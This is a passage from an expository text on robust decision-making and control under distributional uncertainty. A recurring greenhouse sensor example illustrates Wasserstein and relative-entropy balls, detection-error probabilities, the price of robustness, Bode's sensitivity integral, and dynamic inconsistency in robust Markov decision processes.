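Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating "good enough" as a necessary condition and choosing among the options that meet it on other grounds, such as dominance. This would leave the designer with values of k from 0.2 to 0.341. If she also thought the three batches roughly equally likely, she could choose k = 0.34. Her average loss would then be 0.638, almost as low as the Bayesian's 0.636, and she would still meet the limit for the poor batch. With k = 0.1, her average loss would be 0.828. Satisficing therefore need not raise the average loss much, though choosing the *most* robust rule can.

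Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust rule should be good enough under many distributions, rather than the best under as many as possible, as Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. They compare the two approaches to voting systems in which each distribution is a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If the combined policy comes in two versions and its supporters split evenly between them, each version gets 30% of first choices and the tax wins with 40%. If voters can instead approve every policy they find acceptable, most supporters of one version will also approve the other, so the split no longer gives the tax the win. This is a good reason to count acceptable results rather than first places, provided that voters don't set their standards so high that they approve only their favourite.

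Counting the batches for which a rule is good enough has its own difficulty, because the result depends on how the designer lists them. If her limit were 0.7, no k could meet it for the poor batch, but any k from about 0.18 to 0.82 would meet it for the other two. To call such a rule good enough in "two cases out of three", she has to count the batches equally, much as a Bayesian with equal weights would. If she listed the poor batch as two batches, the same rule would succeed in only two cases out of four.

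Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply for someone who counts *priors*. If the evidence supports a set of priors and none of them is the correct one, then a measure of how many of them make an option good enough is not a probability that one of them is true. They concede that this reply doesn't work for someone who counts possible states of the world, since exactly one of those is the true state. The three batches are possible states of the world. With a limit of 0.9, the designer can avoid counting because some rules pass for every batch, but with a limit of 0.7 she has to decide how much each batch should count.

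## Which distributions to guard against

Every method that does without a prior still requires the designer to specify something. The minimax designer had to decide that no sensor was noisier than the poor batch, the penalty designer had to pick θ, and the info-gap designer had to say how much loss the plants could stand. These choices can't be skipped. If the sensor's variance has no upper limit, the minimax choice is k = 0, which turns the controller off. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in choosing experiments. An unrestricted opponent can make every experiment worthless by making the results independent of whatever the experimenter wants to learn.

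Critics say that choosing which distributions to guard against amounts to specifying a prior. Whether they are right depends on what the commonly used sets of distributions contain and how people choose their size.

### Four kinds of set

| Set | What the designer specifies | Example of what it can contain | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite list | each distribution | a loose sensor, if she thought of it | a fourth batch with v = 5 |
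| Moment bounds | mean zero, variance at most 4 | rare errors of 6 degrees | a constant offset |
| Relative-entropy ball | a reference model and a radius | the same errors with different frequencies | errors that are impossible under the reference model |
| Wasserstein ball | a reference model and a radius | errors that are all slightly larger | frequent errors of enormous size |

Of the four, only a finite list can easily include an unusual fault, such as that of the sensor above the heater, whose errors depend on the heating. The other three, as the designer would normally define them, contain only distributions of the error alone. But a list protects only against the faults she thought to include.

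Moment bounds allow distributions of any shape, including some that nobody expects. With mean zero and variance 4, the error could be −6 or 6 with probability 1/18 each and otherwise zero. An error of at least 6 degrees in either direction would then have probability 1/9, compared with 0.0027 for a normal distribution with the same variance. The shape makes no difference in the correction example, where only the variance enters the expected loss. If the designer cared about the chance of a frost instead, her worst case would be an unusual distribution like this one.

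One can also combine the types. Hansen and Sargent (2016), in *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty*, start from a baseline model, add specific alternatives to it, and then add all models that are statistically close to the baseline or to one of the alternatives. The greenhouse designer could likewise model each fault she knows about and add all models statistically close to those.

### An error larger than any in the log

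Suppose the technician has compared the sensor with a better thermometer 100 times and found no error larger than 3 degrees. The sensor could still err by 5 degrees 1% of the time, because an error with a probability of 1% fails to appear in 100 independent readings 37% of the time.

If the designer uses the log as her reference model q, no relative-entropy ball {p : R(p‖q) ≤ r} contains the true distribution, however large r is. An error of 5 has probability zero in the log, so R(p‖q) is infinite for any p that gives it positive probability, as the true distribution does.

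Relative entropy belongs to a family called *φ-divergences*, which have the form

Σ qᵢφ(pᵢ/qᵢ)

for some convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. Relative entropy uses φ(t) = t log t, and the chi-squared divergence uses (t − 1)². *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) works with functions for which φ(t)/t grows without limit. This is exactly the condition that excludes unseen errors. If qᵢ shrinks to zero while pᵢ stays at 0.01, the term qᵢφ(pᵢ/qᵢ) equals 0.01 times φ(t)/t at an ever larger t.

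Swapping the two distributions reverses the result. A ball of the form R(q‖p) ≤ r, which corresponds to φ(t) = −log t, contains distributions with errors that are missing from the log. Moving 1% of the probability to an unseen value gives a divergence of −log 0.99, or about 0.01. The divergence is the same whether the new error is 5 degrees or 5,000, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out in more general terms. With a squared loss, the worst case is therefore infinite for every k above zero, unless the designer limits the possible errors.

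A Wasserstein ball takes the distance into account. In the order-2 version, the cost is the square root of the average squared distance that the probability has to move. Moving 1% of it from 3 to 5 costs

√(0.01 × 2²) = 0.2.

A ball with radius 0.2 therefore contains the true distribution if that distribution otherwise matches the log. For the same Wasserstein distance, the opponent could move one ten-thousandth of the probability by 20 degrees. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends Wasserstein balls for rare events because the resulting solutions still perform well when such events occur.

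The radius also limits how far the root mean square error can rise. If it is 1 in the log, it is at most 1.2 for any distribution in the ball, so the largest variance is 1.44 and the minimax choice is k = 0.41. A ball that includes distributions with errors of 5 degrees therefore need not lead to extreme caution.

### Setting the size from data

*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein ball of radius zero around a log contains only the log itself, while a radius as wide as the whole range of possible errors makes the designer plan for the worst single error. Choosing a sensible radius between these extremes is difficult.

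*Statistical coverage* means making the set just large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes a method by Ben-Tal and colleagues for φ-divergences when the errors can take only m different values. For relative entropy, the radius is approximately

(95% point of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom)/(2N)

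after N readings. If the errors are whole degrees from −3 to 3, then m = 7 and the radius is 0.063 after 100 readings and 0.0063 after 1,000. The formula relies on large samples, so it can fail for an error too rare to have appeared yet. *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems* (2021) sets the radius of a Wasserstein ball from a confidence level in the same spirit, although the number of samples this takes is one of the costs of protection.

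Coverage requires the strongest assumption about the future. The readings must be independent draws from one distribution, and the sensor must keep that distribution when it is in use. The 95% figure accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample, but not for a change in the distribution as the sensor ages.

In *cross-validation*, the designer hides part of the log, computes a rule from the rest for each of several radii, and keeps the radius whose rule does best on the hidden part. The designer does not need to know whether the set contains the true distribution. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) suggests cross-validation for surveys in which a predictive model is used to choose whom to question. Questioning the people about whom the model is least certain saves money if its uncertainty scores are good. If they are bad, the estimate can be worse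 than one from a random sample, as happened with scores from a poorly trained model on data from a Pew post-election survey.

Li and colleagues therefore let an imaginary opponent alter the estimated errors by a vector of length at most c. A large enough c makes the sampling nearly random. They propose choosing c by cross-validation, and found that limiting the vector's length worked better than limiting the relative size of the alterations.

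Cross-validation measures the loss, which is what the designer cares about, and it will choose a small radius if protection didn't reduce the loss on the hidden data. But the hidden data come from the same log as the rest. If the technician recorded that log in a mild week, cross-validation will favour the radius that suits mild weeks and give no guarantee for a cold one.

*Expert bounds* bring in knowledge that isn't in the log. *Data-driven distributionally robust MPC for constrained stochastic systems* (2021) assumes a known limit on the size of the disturbances and combines it with samples to bound their moments. The one-dimensional version uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded quantities can stray. If no error can exceed b, then with 95% confidence the true mean square error is at most the average in the log plus

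b²√(log 20/(2N)).

Suppose the average is 1 after 100 readings. With b = 3, the upper limit is 2.10 and the minimax choice is k = 0.32. With b = 6, the limit is 5.41 and k falls to 0.16, although the readings are the same. The designer therefore can't just take b from the largest error she has seen. She needs a reason to believe that larger errors are impossible, such as an electronic cut-off in the sensor. A bound justified this way can hold even when future errors are distributed quite differently from past ones, but this calculation still requires representative samples.

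### Detection-error probabilities

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) argue in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* that a decision maker should worry about alternatives that are hard to tell apart from her reference model with the data she has. To measure how hard, they imagine a test in which the two models are equally likely beforehand and she picks the one under which the data are more probable. The *detection-error probability* is how often she picks the wrong one.

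Suppose the reference model has independent normal errors with mean zero and variance 1, and the alternative is that the sensor reads 0.2 degrees too high. The test amounts to checking whether the average error is closer to 0 or to 0.2. After 100 readings, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the halfway point is one standard deviation from either mean. She therefore chooses wrongly with probability 0.16. For a shift of δ and N readings, the general formula is

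Φ(−δ√N/2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a 16% chance of missing the offset, she still has reason to guard against it. After 400 readings, the probability is only 0.023.

Exact formulas are rare for more complicated models, so Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound. If L is the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the reference model, the error probability is half the average of min(L, 1) under the reference model. Since min(L, 1) is never more than √L, half the average of √L is an upper limit. In this example, it is

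½e^(−Nδ²/8),

or 0.30 after 100 readings. The bound is easy to compute but fairly loose here, so a designer who relies on it would guard against some alternatives that her data can already reject.

The designer can also use this method to set the penalty weight θ. For each θ, she finds the worst-case model and asks how easily she could have detected it. The table shows the results for the correction example, where the reference variance is 1, assuming 100 independent sensor readings and normally distributed drift and errors.

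| Penalty weight θ | k | Worst-case variance | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| 4/9 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.107 | 0.2 | 4 | less than 0.001 |

To guard against models she would misjudge at least 10% of the time, she should choose θ between 4/9 and 0.96. The minimax choice of k = 0.2 protects her against a sensor that she can practically rule out from her log.

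Anderson and colleagues mostly study shifts in the mean, because frequent measurements reveal a wrong variance much sooner. The moment set in the first table allows a large variance but requires a mean of exactly zero, so it excludes a constant offset, one of the hardest faults to detect.

A fault that is hard to detect may do little harm. For example, with k = 0.5, an offset of 0.2 adds only 0.01 to the expected loss of a single correction. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that their test is in some ways too simple, because it compares only two models, treats both mistakes as equally bad and forces a choice after a fixed amount of data.

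The method assumes that any fault was already present when the designer recorded the log and will continue unchanged. A fault that begins next month won't be in the log, so the designer can't use these probabilities to estimate its size, and it may lie outside the set.

### Sampling error, noise and misspecification

*Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) separates three reasons why a rule that does well on past data may do badly later. The first is *sampling error*. The greenhouse technician has only 100 comparisons, so the frequencies in the log differ from the true ones by chance. The second is *noise*. The better thermometer is accurate only to a tenth of a degree, which adds a small error to every comparison. The third is *misspecification*. The technician has miscopied a few entries, and those are worthless. This is a narrower use of the word than Hansen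 and Sargent's, because the fault lies in some of the data rather than in every model.

More data of the same kind reduces only the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With 10,000 comparisons, the sampling error would be a tenth as large as with 100, but errors from the thermometer and the technician would remain.

Each type of ball suits a different problem. Bennouna and Van Parys use relative entropy in the direction that allows unseen errors, R(log‖p). With clean data, the probability that the worst-case loss over this ball understates the true expected loss falls exponentially as data accumulate. Noise can invalidate this guarantee. If every entry in the log is off by a hundredth of a degree, the recorded values may not overlap with the true ones, in which case the relative entropy between their distributions is infinite.

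A Wasserstein ball handles such small shifts well. Under some conditions on the loss, it protects exactly against noise whose average size is at most the radius. It may have to be much larger to cover sampling error as well. Miscopied entries are also a problem, because a single entry recorded as 300 instead of 3.00 is so far from its true value that covering it can require a large radius.

Bennouna and Van Parys treat the three together by combining relative entropy with the *Lévy–Prokhorov* distance, which lets most of the probability move slightly and a small fraction move any distance. In a portfolio problem with real stock data, they report a significantly better trade-off between risk and return than existing methods give. But the designer still has to judge how noisy the thermometer is and what share of the entries could be worthless, and she may not be able to work out either from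 the log alone.

### Is the set a hidden prior?

Abdulsamad and colleagues, who also use a relative-entropy ball, accept much of the critics' argument. Their experimenter protects herself by raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1, which gives the data less weight when she updates her beliefs. The larger the ball's radius, the smaller α is. They call α subjective and describe choosing it as "a prior modeling choice, much like the choice of" the prior itself.

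Their simulations show that the choice of α can matter. In a comparison of two variants of a product, where the true results varied more than the model assumed, the typical error of the estimates was 0.106 with no protection (α = 1), 0.071 with α = 0.115 and 0.075 with α = 0.056. An experimenter could not have known that the middle value was best without knowing how the model was wrong. In a regression problem with heavy-tailed errors, the typical error under the best designs stayed between 0.247 and 0.257 for every α they tried. They consider it an open problem how to adjust α as data arrive.

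Critics can also point to the edge of the set, because a sharp cut-off at a variance of 4 is at least as strong an assumption as a smooth prior. The edge often matters more than any single weight in a prior. If the poor batch had a variance of 5 instead of 4, the minimax k would fall by 17%, from 0.20 to 0.167, while the equal-weights Bayesian's k would fall by 11%, from 0.364 to 0.324. Even the detection-error method gives two models equal odds at the start, although it uses those odds only to measure how similar the models are.

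Defenders reply that specifying a set takes less information than specifying a prior, because the designer has to say only whether each distribution is in or out, not how much likelier one is than another. This is true in general, but the advantage can disappear in a particular problem. In the correction example, the minimax designer needs only the largest variance, and the Bayesian needs only the mean variance.

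A better argument for sets is that one can sometimes check a limit when one can't check a weight. A long log from the sensor can refute the claim that its variance is at most 4, if the readings vary too much, but no log from a single sensor can refute the claim that a third of all sensors come from the poor batch. Hansen and Sargent add that looking for the worst case shows which doubts could harm the decision most, and so where better evidence or a more careful prior would help, which is useful even to a Bayesian.

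Choosing a set is easier when something outside the method determines its boundary, such as a cut-off in the electronics or a factory test that rejects every sensor with a variance above 4. If the designer picks a radius because the resulting k looks reasonable, she is expressing an opinion about which distributions are plausible and should defend it as she would a prior.

Records can show whether a prior is justified in a given application. If the manufacturer's returns over many years show steady shares of good, middling and poor sensors, the designer can defend a prior based on those shares, and a worst-case rule would ignore that information. If the records show only that every sensor passed the factory test, she can justify the error limit but not any particular shares of good, middling and poor sensors.

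Without either kind of record, she could ask several engineers separately for the largest variance they would expect and for the average variance, and work out the k that each answer implies. Suppose their limits are 3, 4 and 5, and their averages are 1, 2 and 4. The limits give k between 0.17 and 0.25, and the averages give k between 0.2 and 0.5. The engineers' disagreement about the limit therefore affects the decision less than their disagreement about the average, which favours using a set. They could still all be wrong about the limit, so she should compare their answers with the variances of sensors already in service for a few years.

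## What protection costs

The *price of robustness* is the extra loss that a robust rule incurs when the reference model is correct, as when a designer guards against a bad sensor and the sensor turns out to be good. The table compares the rules from earlier sections, ordered from the largest correction to the smallest.

| Rule | k | Loss, v = 0.25 | Loss, v = 1 | Loss, v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
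| Minimax regret | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian, equal weights | 0.364 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Penalty, θ = 4/9 | 0.333 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Worst case | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Info-gap, limit 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Best attainable | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Suppose the middling batch is the reference model. A designer who trusted it fully would choose k = 0.5 and would lose 1.25 if the sensor turned out to be poor. Compared with that choice, the regret rule loses 0.02 more with a middling sensor and 0.25 less with a poor one. The worst-case rule adds nine times as much loss with a middling sensor (0.18) but saves less than twice as much with a poor one (0.45). The info-gap rule adds 0.32 and saves only 0.40, because its extra caution helps only with sensors noisier than any of the three batches.

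Each of the five rules gives up the most when the sensor is good, from 0.20 for the regret rule to 0.61 for the info-gap rule. A designer who thinks the sensor is quite likely to be good should therefore check the first column before choosing a cautious rule.

She can also work out how likely a poor sensor must be for the protection to be worthwhile. If the sensor is either middling or poor, the regret rule beats k = 0.5 on average once the chance of a poor one is above about 7%. The worst-case rule beats the regret rule on average only if that chance is above 44%.

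### Why a little protection is cheap

If the designer lowers k from 0.5 by an amount d, her loss with a middling sensor rises by 2d², while her loss with a poor one falls by 3d − 5d². For d = 0.1, the first loss rises by 0.02 and the second falls by 0.25. The loss curve for the middling sensor is flat at its minimum, k = 0.5, so a small change in k adds very little loss, but the curve for the poor sensor is steep there. The same holds whenever the loss is smooth and the best rule for the reference model isn't already the best rule for the case she is guarding against.

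Taşkesen and colleagues found something similar when they simulated their robust controllers for systems with several periods. The robust controller had a much lower worst-case cost than the ordinary optimal controller, especially for a large radius, and its cost under the reference distribution was not substantially higher, which they call surprising.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove a version of this for rules fitted to data. They penalise the opponent for departing from the data, as in the penalty view. A small amount of robustness then reduces the variance of the reward on new data, and its effect on the average reward is almost an order of magnitude smaller.

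In one example by Gotoh and colleagues, an investor divides her money among ten assets after seeing only 50 months of returns. Every level of robustness they tried lowered her average utility, but one cut the variance by 42% while lowering the average by only 0.07%. For a model that classifies breast tumours, a little robustness improved the average by 1.1% and cut the variance by 33%. Gotoh and colleagues warn that such gains in the average are small, can't be relied on and disappear as the data accumulate. Their theorem also covers only small amounts of robustness. In their experiments, larger amounts worsened the average more and brought less benefit.

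### When protection pays for itself

Suppose a designer tests ten equally good controller settings, and each test measures the loss with a normal error of standard deviation 0.1. If she picks the setting with the lowest measured loss, that measurement will be 0.15 too low on average, because she has selected the test with the most favorable error. This bias grows with the number of settings she tests. Smith and Winkler described it in 2006 as the *optimizer's curse*.

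The curse matters for the price of robustness because the reference model is usually an estimate. Suppose the greenhouse sensor is middling, but the designer knows only two of its errors, which she measured with a better thermometer. She takes the average of their squares, s², as the variance. With a Wasserstein radius of ρ, she allows for a standard deviation of s + ρ and sets k = 1/(1 + (s + ρ)²). The table shows how far her average loss exceeds the best attainable loss of 0.5 if the errors are normal.

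| Radius ρ | Two measured errors | Unlimited measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.115 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.076 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.180 |

With two measurements, a radius of 0.2 removes a third of the extra loss, even though the sensor is no worse than average. The loss is high when both errors happen to be small, because she then mistakes the sensor for an excellent one and sets k far too high. A small radius corrects most of that. A radius of 1 is too large even with so little data, and once she knows the variance exactly, any radius above zero increases the loss.

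### How the price grows with the radius

Martin and Belgioioso study this question for feedback over several periods. The designer knows the system's matrices but not the distribution of the noise. She has N independent samples of the noise, each recording the starting state, every disturbance and every sensor error in one run. She subtracts the samples' mean, draws a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around them, and picks the linear controller with the lowest worst-case cost over the zero-mean distributions in the ball. Martin and Belgioioso compare this controller's cost under the true distribution with that of an "oracle", the best linear controller for that distribution.

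If the ball contains the true distribution, they show that

true cost of the robust controller ≤ oracle's cost × (1 + 2ρ(2β + ρ)/λ).

Here β² is the largest variance of the samples in any direction, and λ is the smallest variance of the true noise in any direction. When the radius ρ is small, the term 4βρ/λ dominates, so the extra loss grows at most in proportion to ρ. For larger ρ, it grows at most in proportion to ρ².

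The proof uses the fact that moving a distribution by ρ changes its standard deviation in any direction by at most ρ. A variance of β² can therefore rise to at most (β + ρ)², a change of ρ(2β + ρ). The variances of the true distribution and any other distribution in the ball each differ from the sample variance by at most this amount, so they differ from each other by at most twice this amount. The robust controller's true cost is at most its worst-case cost, which is at most the oracle's worst-case cost, because no linear controller has a lower worst case than the robust one. The oracle's worst-case cost exceeds its true cost by at most the fraction in the formula, because the cost is linear in the covariances.

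With β and λ both equal to 1, the bound allows an extra loss of 4% for a radius of 0.01 and 42% for a radius of 0.1. The actual extra loss can be much smaller. In the correction example, if the reference model is exactly right, a designer who guards against sensor errors within 0.1 of it loses only 0.9% more than she has to.

To keep the extra cost below a fraction ε, the designer needs a small radius, and she needs many samples to be confident that such a small ball contains the true distribution. For small ε, the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/εᵈ, where d is the dimension of the noise. With d = 14, halving ε multiplies the number of samples by about 16,000. The formula for the right radius also contains λ, which depends on the unknown distribution.

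Martin and Belgioioso tested the bound on a double integrator, the standard model of an object pushed along a line by a force. The controller acts for five periods and receives only noisy position measurements. The true noise is standard normal and, by their count, has 14 dimensions. They computed robust controllers for radii from 0.0001 to 2 and for 50 to 50,000 samples, and repeated this ten times.

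With 50 or 100 samples, the true cost fell at first as the radius grew, as it did for the designer with two measurements, but with plentiful data it only rose. For large radii, the extra cost settled at about the same value regardless of sample size, so more data can't make up for a radius that is too wide. Adding samples also brought diminishing improvements and made the computation take much longer.

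The simulation doesn't meet all the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires noise with thinner tails than the normal distribution, and with 14 dimensions even 50,000 samples are far too few to ensure that the ball contains the true distribution. The extra cost still grew with the radius much as the formula predicts, and the bound often held even when the true distribution lay outside the ball. This is some evidence that the theorem requires more samples than necessary, but it comes from one small system, and the controller was always tested on the distribution that the samples came from.

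### Systems that are expensive to protect

The performance lost to protection also depends on the system. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add a second disturbance to the usual random noise, from an opponent with limited average power. If the controller can measure the whole state, the best response is an H-infinity controller whose γ depends on the opponent's power. They then calculate how much worse this controller performs on average than the ordinary optimal controller if the opponent never acts.

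For noise of variance σ², the extra cost is at most a constant times

σ²/(γ⁴ν),

where ν measures how easily the control action can move the state in the direction where it has least influence. In a greenhouse with one weak heater, ν is small because it takes a lot of effort to change the temperature in that zone. Lee and colleagues also give a lower bound, which is large when disturbances strongly excite some part of the ordinary optimal loop. So protection is cheap when the controls reach everything well and expensive when a disturbance can build up somewhere. In simulations with incomplete measurements, they found that poor control and poor measurement made each other's effect on the price worse.

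Because of the factor γ⁴, the performance loss grows steeply as the designer tightens the guarantee. In the compost example, a controller designed for γ = 4 performs 0.3% worse than the ordinary optimum under random disturbances. The loss is 6% for γ = 2 and 25% for γ = 1.56, the lowest achievable value.

### A cost that no controller can remove

Some of the cost of feedback doesn't depend on the noise distribution or on how cautious the designer is. Suppose the target temperature moves up and down at some frequency ω. The *sensitivity* |S(ω)| is the size of the tracking error relative to the target's movement. Without feedback it is 1, so feedback helps at frequencies where the sensitivity is below 1 and does harm where it is above 1. Hendrik Bode found that, for a linear loop with one input and one output whose response fades fast enough at high frequencies,

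∫ log|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable growth rates),

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero up. The right-hand side is zero if nothing in the loop is unstable. Any improvement at some frequencies then comes with an equal deterioration at others, on a logarithmic scale. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. As *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) explains, an unstable system is worse off, because the deterioration must exceed the improvement.

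The compost greenhouse is unstable, since deviations grow by 20% between readings. Under the corresponding discrete-time law, the average of log|S| over all frequencies equals log 1.2 for every K that stabilises the loop. Here is how the three controllers from the section on control engineering distribute log|S| across frequencies.

| K | Sensitivity to a steady shift in the target | Sensitivity to a target that alternates at every reading |
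|---|---|---|
| 0.367 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.47 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The least-effort controller has a sensitivity of 1.2 at every frequency. The strongest controller follows slow changes well but more than doubles the error for the fastest ones. No choice of K, and no other linear controller, can bring the average sensitivity across frequencies below 1.2.

In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) calls the conserved quantity "dirt". A designer who digs a hole at low frequencies, by reducing the sensitivity there, has to pile the dirt up at other frequencies. The printed version, Stein (2003), explains why it can't be spread harmlessly thin over the endless range of high frequencies. Keeping the sensitivity just above 1 over a wide range requires the loop to respond very precisely throughout that range. Real hardware stops behaving predictably above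 some frequency, the *available bandwidth*, so all the dirt has to fit below it.

This explains why a short stick is harder to balance on the hand than a long one. A short stick falls faster, and a person can respond to movements only up to about two cycles per second. If we take that limit as 12 radians per second, the lowest possible peak in sensitivity is about 2.3 for a one-metre stick and 4.5 for a 30-centimetre one.

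Stein's main case is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to gain efficiency, which made it violently unstable at lower speeds. There its pitch could diverge at a rate of 6 per second, doubling an error in about an eighth of a second. Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second and assumed that the controller had to perform well up to 3. The lowest achievable peak is then

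exp((π × 6 + 3)/40) = 1.73.

A realistic loop of this shape has a phase margin of about 35 degrees, but the military specification required 45. Giving up good performance altogether would lower the peak only to 1.60. Several teams had worked on the design with advanced optimisation methods and argued about why none of them could meet the specification. The aircraft eventually flew with a special exemption. As a rule of thumb, Stein recommends an available bandwidth at least ten times the unstable growth rate.

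### Measuring the price in advance

Stein's calculation needs only three numbers, so an engineer can do it before designing anything. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer checked it for NASA against detailed models of the X-29. He agrees with Stein's bandwidth of 40 but attributes it to the actuators and the control law, whereas Stein attributed it to the flexing airframe and the computer's sampling rate. The control law alone had raised the bandwidth from about 25 to 40, so the limit depends partly on the control law and not only on the hardware, as Stein had assumed it did.

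Grauer also tried the method on the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft that is about half as unstable. A bandwidth estimated from the hardware made the aircraft look more robust than its detailed models showed. He concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits. Once a model of the loop exists, the peak sensitivity is a better measure, because its reciprocal shows how close the loop comes to instability when gain and timing are wrong at the same time, which separate gain and phase margins can miss.

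For a rule fitted to data, Gotoh and colleagues recommend the *bootstrap*. The designer draws many artificial data sets from her data, fits the rule to each at several levels of robustness, and plots the average reward against its variance. She can then choose the level beyond which more robustness would lower the average reward a lot but reduce the variance only a little. If the investor had used cross-validation on the average alone, she would have chosen no robustness. The customary confidence levels of 90% or more would have put her at the very cautious end of the curve.

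The radius must be chosen most carefully when the opponent can act afresh at every moment. Blanchet and colleagues note that even a small change in the radius then has a large effect on performance. The designer should compute performance under the reference model for several radii around the one she prefers. If performance barely changes, she can choose a larger radius. If it worsens quickly as the radius grows, she should spend money on a better sensor or a longer log before increasing the radius.

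## Learning from feedback as it arrives

A longer log is worth collecting only if the designer's rule uses it. A Bayesian's rule does so automatically, and new data never give her a reason to abandon an earlier plan. As Hansen and Sargent show, this is because with a single prior, the expected loss of a plan is a sum with a separate term for each possible observation. Minimising the whole sum in advance leads to the same actions as waiting for the observation and then minimising its term, provided that her plan for one observation doesn't restrict what she can do after another. A worst-case chooser minimises the largest of many such sums, one for each distribution in her set, and that maximum doesn't split into a separate term for each observation.

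### A plan that doesn't survive the evidence

Suppose a timer opens the greenhouse vent on half of all nights, at random. The designer can heat at full power, which costs 0.6 in fuel, or use an economy setting, which costs nothing if the vent is shut but loses 1 in frosted plants if it is open. Before she chooses, a lamp shows "open" or "shut", but its wires may be crossed. She knows only that the lamp is right with some probability π between 0.1 and 0.9.

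If she uses the economy setting whatever the lamp shows, her expected loss is 0.5 for every π, because the vent is open half the time. Full heating gives a loss of 0.6, and following the lamp could give an expected loss of 0.75 if π is 0.1. She therefore minimizes her worst-case expected loss by using the economy setting every night.

Then the lamp shows "open". The probability that the vent is open is now π, which could be 0.9, so the economy setting has a worst-case loss of 0.9 and she switches to full heating. If the lamp had shown "shut", the probability would have been 1 − π, which could also be 0.9, and she would have switched too. Her loss is therefore 0.6 every night, whereas her original plan would have had an average loss of 0.5 whatever π is, so she would do better to disconnect the lamp.

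Decision theorists call this reversal *dynamic inconsistency*. Here it comes from *dilation*, in which an observation widens the range of probabilities whatever its result. The chance of an open vent was exactly 0.5 before she looked and anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 afterwards. The update is correct for each π, but the worst π is 0.9 after "open" and 0.1 after "shut". When she plans ahead, she evaluates each plan using a single worst π for both signals, but when she waits, she uses the worst π for the signal she received.

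Ellsberg's urn produces a similar reversal. Someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" has in effect planned to bet on black if she learns that the ball isn't yellow. Once she learns this, the probability of red is at least a third, while the probability of black could be zero, so she bets on red.

### Sets that factor over time

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed fixing this by allowing only *rectangular* sets of distributions. A rectangular set has a separate list of allowed probabilities for each step and each history, and any combination of choices from these lists is allowed. The worst case for the whole plan then consists of the worst cases at each step, so planning ahead and choosing later give the same answer.

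To make her set rectangular, the designer has to add the case in which the vent is open with probability 0.9 after either signal. She now plans on full heating from the start and sticks to it. But in the added case the vent would be open on 90% of nights, and she knows that it is open on half of them. Her choices are now consistent because she has stopped using the one probability she was sure of, and her loss is still 0.6.

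Rectangular sets are popular anyway because they make long problems computable. A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of such problems. In each period the decision-maker sees a state s, picks an action a and receives a payoff u(s, a), and the system moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. In a *robust* Markov decision process, nature picks those probabilities from a set P(s, a). Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, worked out the theory for rectangular sets in 2005. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, give its central formula, the *robust Bellman equation*:

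v(s) = max over a of {u(s, a) + d × min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)v(s′)}.

Here v(s) is the best total payoff the decision-maker can guarantee from state s, and d is a discount factor below 1. To solve the equation, one starts with any guess at v, puts it into the right-hand side to get a new guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most d. For general non-rectangular sets, the problem is computationally intractable.

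Rectangularity also rules out learning about the uncertain probabilities. Suppose the greenhouse designer lets the sensor's variance be anything from 0.25 to 4 at each reading, with no link between readings. Even if the spread of a thousand readings clearly indicates a sensor from the good batch, she must allow for a poor one at the next reading. She therefore keeps k = 0.2 and loses 0.65 per correction, although k = 0.8 would lose only 0.20. Her choice is sensible if someone could swap the sensor overnight, but needlessly cautious if the sensor stays the same. Blanchet and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the opponent move only once, but they had to give up dynamic programming.

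Blesch and Eisenhauer studied how this caution changes decisions in John Rust's economic model, in which a manager decides each month whether to maintain a bus or replace its engine. Maintenance costs more as the mileage rises, and the manager has to estimate how far a bus will run in a month from limited records. For each mileage, they assumed the worst distribution within a relative-entropy ball around the estimate, with the ball's size set by a confidence level. At 95% confidence, this raised the probability of a very high-mileage month from 1.2% to 2.5%. The robust manager also kept old engines longer, choosing maintenance 43% of the time at 75,000 miles, compared with 25% for a manager who trusted the estimate.

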